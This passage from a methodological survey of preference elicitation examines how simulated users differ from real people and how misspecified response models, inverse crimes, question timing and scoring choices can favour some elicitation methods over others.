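The simulated conversations gave the correct overall order but were worse at predicting individuals. The swapped pair is weak evidence against simulated judging, because people rated the system trained on individual feedback only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the other, and its lead in first-place rankings was not significant.

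The last two columns matter more for preference elicitation, which aims to find out what one person wants. If a simulated user picks its human counterpart's favourite 32% of the time, a method could recover all of the simulated user's preferences and still reveal very little about the person. Even people did not match themselves perfectly. The 68.8% figure compares their rankings with ratings they gave in the same trial, so it reflects the difference between two ways of answering, not changes in their preferences over time.

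The simulated users' strong bias towards whichever system came first partly explains how the overall order could be right when so many individual rankings were wrong. They ranked the system in first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in last position best 7.2% of the time, whereas people ranked the system in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers had randomised the positions, so the bias added errors to individual rankings without favouring any system overall. If the positions had been fixed, the simulation could have produced the wrong winner.

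The simulated users also repeated details of their profiles word for word more than people did, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.4 on a 1-to-10 scale rated by a language model. In an elicitation test, a simulated user that does this could reveal items on the checklist without being asked a good question. Leakage of the profile to the method itself is a separate problem that can also raise scores.

*PRISM-X* tested a simple, common way of simulating users, with a model from 2024. More elaborate simulators or newer models may do better, though a more capable model isn't necessarily a more realistic respondent.

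### Cooperative customers and higher success rates

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. The tasks came from customer service, not preference elicitation. For example, an AI agent had to help a customer book a flight or return an order while following company rules. The people also played assigned roles instead of pursuing their own goals.

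The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers tended to give more details at once and complain less when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

Four models trained specifically to imitate people had the opposite effect, with success rates below the rate with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the complex instructions. One of these models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator could therefore produce a realistic success rate by accident if its cooperation made some tasks too easy and its failures to follow instructions made others too hard.

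If a simulated user revealed everything at the start, an elicitation method's questions would be almost redundant. Zhang and colleagues and Ning and colleagues both prevent this by telling their simulated users never to volunteer information. But when a question matches a hidden item, these users know the answer and give it in full. Real people may need to see an example before they know what they want, as in Li and colleagues' email task.

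Better instructions may not make simulated users more like people. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person. The prompt made some of the model's habits more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Similarity tended to rise with general ability among OpenAI's GPT models, but not reliably in other model families. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

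The human study used only one agent, so it can't show whether realistic users would change which agent does best. If cooperative customers raise every agent's success rate by 14 points, their ranking stays the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### When realistic behaviour removes a bias

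If unrealistic behaviour inflates a score, making the simulated user more realistic should correct it. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested this idea in conversational search, where someone looks for information over several messages. It compared simulated users' messages with messages written by the organisers of a search competition, which stood in for real users' messages. The organisers' messages averaged 12.8 words, and a prompted language model's averaged 37.5.

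No prompt made the simulated messages hard to recognise. The researchers trained a classifier to tell them from the organisers' messages. It scored 0.88 with the original prompt and 0.84 with the best alternative, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When a small model trained on the organisers' messages wrote the simulated ones, the classifier scored 0.45. Human annotators picked out the simulated user in at least 28 of 30 trials with the prompted model, but in only 4 to 11 of 30 with the trained one. Guessing would be right in about 15, so at least one annotator seems to have found the simulated user more human than the organisers.

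The researchers then ran each user's messages through a search engine and scored the results from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when relevant passages appeared near the top. The table shows how much higher or lower each simulated user scored than the organisers.

| Simulated user | Average words in the search | Difference, 2024 collection | Difference, 2023 collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 28 | +0.136 | +0.009 |
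| Prompt asking for short messages | 9 | +0.087 | −0.028 |
| Original messages cut to a realistic length | 11 | +0.071 | −0.042 |
| Trained on the organisers' messages | 12 | +0.014 | +0.015 |

For the 2024 collection, the organisers' searches scored 0.016 on average, and all the untrained simulated users made the search engine look significantly better than it was. The organisers' searches found nothing relevant in 86% of cases. In those cases, the model with the original prompt found a relevant passage 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the trained model. Shorter messages reduced the bias by less than half, so length explained only part of it. None of the differences in the 2023 collection was significant, but that test had only 41 messages.

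Training may not have removed the bias entirely. The remaining difference of 0.014 is not statistically significant, but if it is real, it nearly doubles the organisers' score of 0.016. If the search engine had to score at least 0.05 before release, the trained model would still lead to the right decision, but the model with the original prompt would not.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more realistic messages improved the estimate of how well a search system serves its users but did not change which systems ranked best. A separate language model judged how relevant the retrieved passages were, and its ranking of 12 systems already agreed fairly well with that of human assessors, with rank correlations of 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 in three collections.

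The same approach might help in preference elicitation, but a search message is different from an answer about one's own tastes. Researchers would need records of people answering an elicitation method's questions. These records would come from existing methods, and a new method's questions might bring out behaviour missing from the training data.

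## How the mismatch favours some methods over others

To build a simulated respondent, an experimenter must decide how rewards turn into answers, which features matter, how often the respondent errs and how much effort each question takes. Any of these decisions can favour one method over another, though human studies have biases too. Researchers have shown some of these effects in simulations, while others follow from arithmetic, and the size of those others with real people is unknown.

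### When the method and the respondent share a formula

Suppose the news reader with weights (3, 1) and β = 1 answers two questions many times. One offers a science article, with features (1, 0), or an article with neither feature. The other offers a local article, with features (0, 1), or an article with neither. The reader picks the science article 95% of the time and the local one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, each weight equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the reader picks the article with that feature. If a method assumes this formula, its estimates therefore approach ln(0.953/0.047) = 3 and ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, the true weights.

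Now suppose a reader with the same weights picks the better article 90% of the time, no matter how much better it is, like the Mistake teacher in B-Pref. The odds are 9 to 1 for both questions, so both estimated weights approach ln 9, or about 2.2. This estimate points in the same direction as A = (1, 1), and its alignment with the reader's weights is 0.89. More answers only increase the method's confidence in this estimate. The table shows typical odds after 100 answers, 50 to each question, if the method starts with even odds on the two sets of weights.

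| Reader with weights (3, 1) | Picks science | Picks local | Estimate approaches | Odds after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | 95% | 73% | (3, 1) | 760 to 1 for (3, 1) |
| Errs 10% of the time | 90% | 90% | (2.2, 2.2) | 270 to 1 for (2.2, 2.2) |

A method with the right model of the errors would learn from these two questions only that both weights are positive.

A response model is misspecified if no setting of its weights gives answers their true probabilities. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) counts wrong assumptions about noise as one form of this. In 1966 Robert Berk described how Bayesian updating in such cases settles on the weights with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. Those weights depend on which questions the method asks, whereas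 in a correct model the true weights give zero divergence whatever the questions.

The reader with the flat error rate shows this dependence. If the method also asks equally often about (1, 0) against (0, 1), this reader picks science 90% of the time, and the estimate approaches (3.3, 1.6) instead of (2.2, 2.2), with an alignment of 0.99. The extra question wouldn't change the final estimate for the Bradley–Terry reader.

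In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) showed that such a mismatch can reverse which of two methods performs better. Their simulated respondents chose whether to accept or decline gambles. One method picked the most informative gambles and the other picked gambles at random. Both assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability. When respondents followed that theory, the informative gambles led to good predictions sooner. When respondents followed cumulative prospect theory, a better description of how people gamble, the informative gambles led to worse predictions than random ones.

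*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that the method that chooses its questions uses the response model twice, first to select the questions and then to interpret the answers. In the experiments by Sloman and colleagues, assuming that choices were noisier than they were reduced the harm but led to weaker conclusions from the same answers. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) argues that a method needs protection at both stages, because questions optimised for the wrong model can be ineffective or even counterproductive.

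### How much a wrong response model matters

Some mismatches do no serious damage. For example, if the reader follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 0.5 and the method assumes β = 1, the estimate approaches (1.5, 0.5), whose direction is still correct.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied rewards learned from demonstrations and proved results in both directions. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the reward. Their proof uses a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that the method observes, which is unlikely in practice. For smoother behaviour they proved that

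average squared weight error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the weights move away from their best values. Halving the divergence between the model and the person then halves the limit on the error. Small mismatches also led to small reward errors in their experiments, including one with a bias derived from real human demonstrations.

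Larger mistakes about how people choose can badly distort the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. A method that assumes the person saw both will conclude that the nearby reward can't be much worse. In the paper's simulations, the harm from assuming the wrong kind of behaviour was much larger than the differences between the kinds of behaviour themselves. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and updates towards the opposite of the true reward.

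BED-LLM is evidence that a mismatch does not always hurt the method that relies on a response model. Choudhury and colleagues tested film recommendations with 200 simulated users. Their method's advantage was clearest when the questions and answers came from different families of language model, although the model that gave the answers also rated the films.

### Inverse crimes

Scientists who reconstruct a hidden object from measurements face the same testing problem. David Colton and Rainer Kress introduced the term "inverse crime" for using the same mathematical model to create artificial data and to reconstruct the object from them, and they warned that this makes the reconstruction trivial (Wirgin, 2004, *The inverse crime*). Hong and colleagues describe reward learning as an inverse problem too, with the reward as the hidden object and the person's behaviour as the measurements.

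Using the same model to generate and reconstruct data can hide the model's errors, as a simple version of Wirgin's calculation shows. Suppose a hidden quantity p produces the measurement p + 0.5p², but the experimenter reconstructs p by assuming that the measurement equals p. If p is 0.4, the measurement is 0.48, so the reconstruction is 20% too high. If the experimenter had generated the data with the simpler model, the reconstruction would have been perfect.

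Wirgin nevertheless defends matched simulations because they can reveal when several answers fit the same data. For example, one measurement of light reflected from a mirror fits many possible positions of the mirror, and a second measurement at another frequency can help rule out the false ones. In preference elicitation, a matched simulation can similarly show that choices alone never separate the size of a reader's weights from β.

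*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the inside of a body from electrical measurements, treats recovery with the same model that created the data as a basic check that the program works. It recommends using an independent model to create the data for further tests. *AdjointFlow* (2026) follows this practice by training a reconstruction method on data from one numerical solver and testing it on data from less precise ones.

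Researchers testing an elicitation method can do the same by simulating answers with several response models that the method doesn't assume. The results will be informative about people only if some of those models resemble how people answer.

### When the true reward uses only the listed features

In many simulations, a method with a fixed list of features always has the right list. For example, in *PREF-XAI* (2026), which learns what kinds of explanation a person prefers, the simulated user's true utility function has the same mathematical form as the one the method fits.

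Suppose instead that the news reader also dislikes long articles, with weights of 3 on science, 1 on local interest and −2 on length. The method's list leaves out length. If every science article in the question pool is long and every other article is short, length always equals science, so

3 × science + 1 × local − 2 × length = 1 × science + 1 × local

The method therefore chooses A. A predicts choices from that pool as well as the full reward would, so held-out choices from the same pool can't reveal the missing feature. But the reader values a short science article at 3 and a short local article at 1, while A gives them the same value.

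An open question such as "What puts you off an article?" might reveal the reader's dislike of length in one answer. A neural network that takes whole articles as input could also learn it, provided the pool included some short science articles. A test can't show either advantage if the simulated reader cares only about the two listed features. The size of this effect can only be inferred, because it depends on how often real people care about something the researchers left out.

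In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) tested a method for cases where context changes how much a feature matters. For instance, a robot's distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot. Their method adjusts each feature for context and then learns a reward from the adjusted features. The simulated true rewards were weighted sums of such adjusted features. The method reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions as rival methods that had to learn the effects of context from comparisons of whole situations. Part of that advantage may come from the structure the method shared with the true rewards.

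Results from human participants suggest that a short list is sometimes enough. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, language models given a participant's answers and explanations were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate when they were also given the participant's learned weights, but they were still no more accurate than the weighted sum alone. However, the test questions described every option by the same six measures, so participants could not act on anything else they cared about.

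### When every question is equally hard to answer

A simulation that uses one β for every method leaves out differences in how hard people find the questions. In the pilot by Basu and colleagues, the estimated β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question.

Suppose there are two candidate readers at even odds, who prefer opposite options by a reward gap of 0.5. The probability p that a reader answers correctly, and the information in the answer, are

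p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5β))

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| β | Correct answers | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 69% | 0.11 bits |
| 5.65 | 94% | 0.69 bits |

One answer at the higher β is about as informative as six at the lower β. A simulation that used a β of 1.6 for both methods would remove this advantage from the method with the easier questions.

β multiplies the reward, so both estimates hold only for the reward scale the researchers used. If every weight were doubled, the same person's β would be half as large.

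Even when β is the same for all questions, its value can determine which kind of question looks best. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. When the simulated people were very reliable, demonstrations were more informative, but when they were careless, comparisons were. A careless person giving a demonstration can pick from many uninformative actions, whereas a well-chosen comparison limits them to two useful options.

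Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. With the two candidate readers from earlier, weighted (2, 0) and (0, 2), one choice between black holes and the town council changes the odds by a factor of exp(2β), which is 7.4 if the method assumes β = 1 and about 22,000 if it assumes β = 5. A science lover whose real β is 0.5 will choose the council 27% of the time. After one such answer, a method that assumes β = 5 would be almost certain that the reader cares only about local news.

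In a small study, seven people gave feedback according to known rewards, and the interface for demonstrations was deliberately awkward. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback improved what the method learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the method could choose which kind of feedback to request.

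Researchers also make different assumptions about which pairs people find hard. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that a constant noise setting favours questions about options that are far apart. At β = 1, an answer gives 0.16 bits if the reward gap is 1 and 0.72 bits if it is 3. If the noise grows in proportion to the distance between the options, tripling that distance in the same direction adds no information. The paper suggests that people may struggle when options are very close together or have too little in common. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* instead adds the same error rate to every question, on the grounds that real users make mistakes however far apart the options are. A method that prefers distant pairs could do well under one of these assumptions and poorly under another.

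### Counting questions instead of minutes

An open question can reveal more than a comparison but usually takes longer to answer. The figures below are invented and assume that each answer adds new information.

| | 20 comparisons | 5 open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total time | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Information per question | 0.4 bits | 1.5 bits |
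| Total information | 8 bits | 7.5 bits |
| Information per minute | 2.4 bits | 1.5 bits |

With a budget of five questions, the open questions yield 7.5 bits and the comparisons yield 2. The comparisons do better on a budget of five minutes, because there is time for 30 of them, yielding 12 bits, but only five open questions. At these speeds, an open question has to yield more than six times as much information as a comparison to be the better use of time. The GATE study counted turns with its simulated personas but minutes in its main results with people, so its two sets of scores could favour different methods even if the personas and the people gave the same answers.

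Question counts can also leave out preparatory questions. Each method that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested used 100 questions to learn a representation before learning any rewards. If one method then needs 5 questions to learn a reward and another needs 50, the first needs 90% fewer. With the preparatory questions included, the totals are 105 and 150, so the first needs 30% fewer. The percentage difference would be larger if the robot used the same representation to learn many rewards.

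Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time and mental effort each kind of feedback requires. A simulation could include time by assigning each question the number of seconds people typically take to answer it, but researchers would first have to measure this for every kind of question.

### How human scores favour some methods

Inconsistent answers make good methods look more alike. Suppose one method identifies a person's real preference in 90% of pairs and another does so in 80%. If the person's answers match their real preferences 80% of the time, the expected accuracies are

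0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6, so an experimenter needs about 900 independent answers per method, instead of about 200, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The expected order of the methods stays the same, but a tie becomes more likely in a small study. The noise ceiling can show that inconsistency has limited the scores, but it can't recover a difference that the study was too small to detect.

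Ratings can reverse the order if they include the experience of teaching the method. Suppose people give equal weight to the final result and the teaching session. A method that deserves 8 out of 10 for its result and 4 for its session gets an overall rating of 6, while a method that deserves 6 and 7 gets 6.5. In the study by Dennler and colleagues, people's ranking of the methods matched the quality of the movements they had seen while teaching. Participants in the study by Basu and colleagues thought the robot that asked about features was more intelligent, effective and trustworthy. Its questions may have given this impression regardless of what it had learned, although people also preferred its driving.

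A test can favour methods that ask questions in the test's own format. Suppose our reader acts on weights of (3, 1) when comparing articles side by side, but on (1, 1) when deciding what to read during the day. A method that asks for comparisons recovers (3, 1), and one that asks about daily reading recovers (1, 1). On the three test pairs from the earlier accuracy example, the first method has an expected accuracy of 78% and the second 70%, even though the second better describes the reader's everyday choices.

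Nobody knows how often elicitation studies favour a method by testing it with the same type of question it uses. This may have helped the slider, because the slider study also tested with slider answers. But in the study by Handa and colleagues, open questions beat comparisons on a test made of comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions.

### Whether a shared bias cancels out

Researchers could reply that an unrealistic respondent is unrealistic for every method, so the comparison remains fair. If each method's score is its real performance plus a bias, then

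measured difference = real difference + (bias of the first method − bias of the second)

The bias disappears only if it is the same for both.

*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) makes this reply about its own experiments. The researchers trained networks to restore damaged images, using a different measure of error for each network, and created the training and test data with the same process. They conceded that this could count as an inverse crime but expected the error measures to rank in the same order if the process changed. The order did stay the same when they varied the width of the blur. The reply was reasonable there because only the error measure differed between the networks being compared.

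Elicitation methods often differ in the part that depends on the respondent. In the gambling simulation, both methods used the same wrong theory to interpret answers, but only one also used it to choose questions, and that method lost its advantage.

Tang and colleagues explain how the same mismatch can help one method and harm another. They split a method's squared prediction error into three parts:

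error = m² + e² + 2me

where m is the error of the best prediction that the assumed model allows, and e is the further error from learning on limited data. (They average each part over the test cases.) Suppose the best available model overrates an article by 2. One method overrates the article by another 1, so its squared error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Another method is off by 1 in the opposite direction, so its squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. With the right model, m would be 0 and the two methods would tie.

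The order of the methods can also stay the same when the mismatch is in elicitation. Basu and colleagues varied how reliably simulated respondents answered the feature question, while the method kept assuming a coefficient of 2.5. Its performance ranged from that of comparisons alone, when the feature answers were random, to that of a method with perfect respondents. The extra question therefore didn't make the method worse than comparisons alone in this test, although the respondents made no errors in the comparisons themselves.

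### Which scores favour which family

The table applies these mechanisms to three families of methods, which use hand-crafted features, neural reward models, or language models that write their own questions. Most rows are inferences from how the scores work, because few studies compare all three families. A strong method can still get the best result on a score that favours another family.

| Score | Family it tends to favour | Reason | Evidence |
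|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alignment | Hand-crafted features | The other families usually return no weights for the true features | Follows from the definition |
| Regret, when the true reward uses the method's features | Hand-crafted features | The method already has the right structure and has to learn only a few numbers | Inferred |
| True return after thousands of simulated answers | Neural reward models | Answers cost almost nothing, so a need for many of them is no handicap | Inferred |
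| Share of a hidden checklist recovered | Language-model questioning | One well-worded question can release several items | Follows from the release rules in VagueBench |
| Performance after a fixed number of questions | Language-model questioning with open questions | A long answer counts the same as a quick choice | Shown by the calculation, but depends on the answers |
| Performance after a fixed number of minutes | Hand-crafted features or neural models that use quick comparisons | People can answer more questions in the time | Shown by the calculation, but GATE's open questions still beat labelling articles |
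| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Hand-crafted features or neural models trained on comparisons | The test resembles the training questions | Inferred, with a counterexample from Handa and colleagues |
| Ratings of the whole session | No particular family | Pleasant questions and visible progress can raise the rating | Consistent with the study by Dennler and colleagues |
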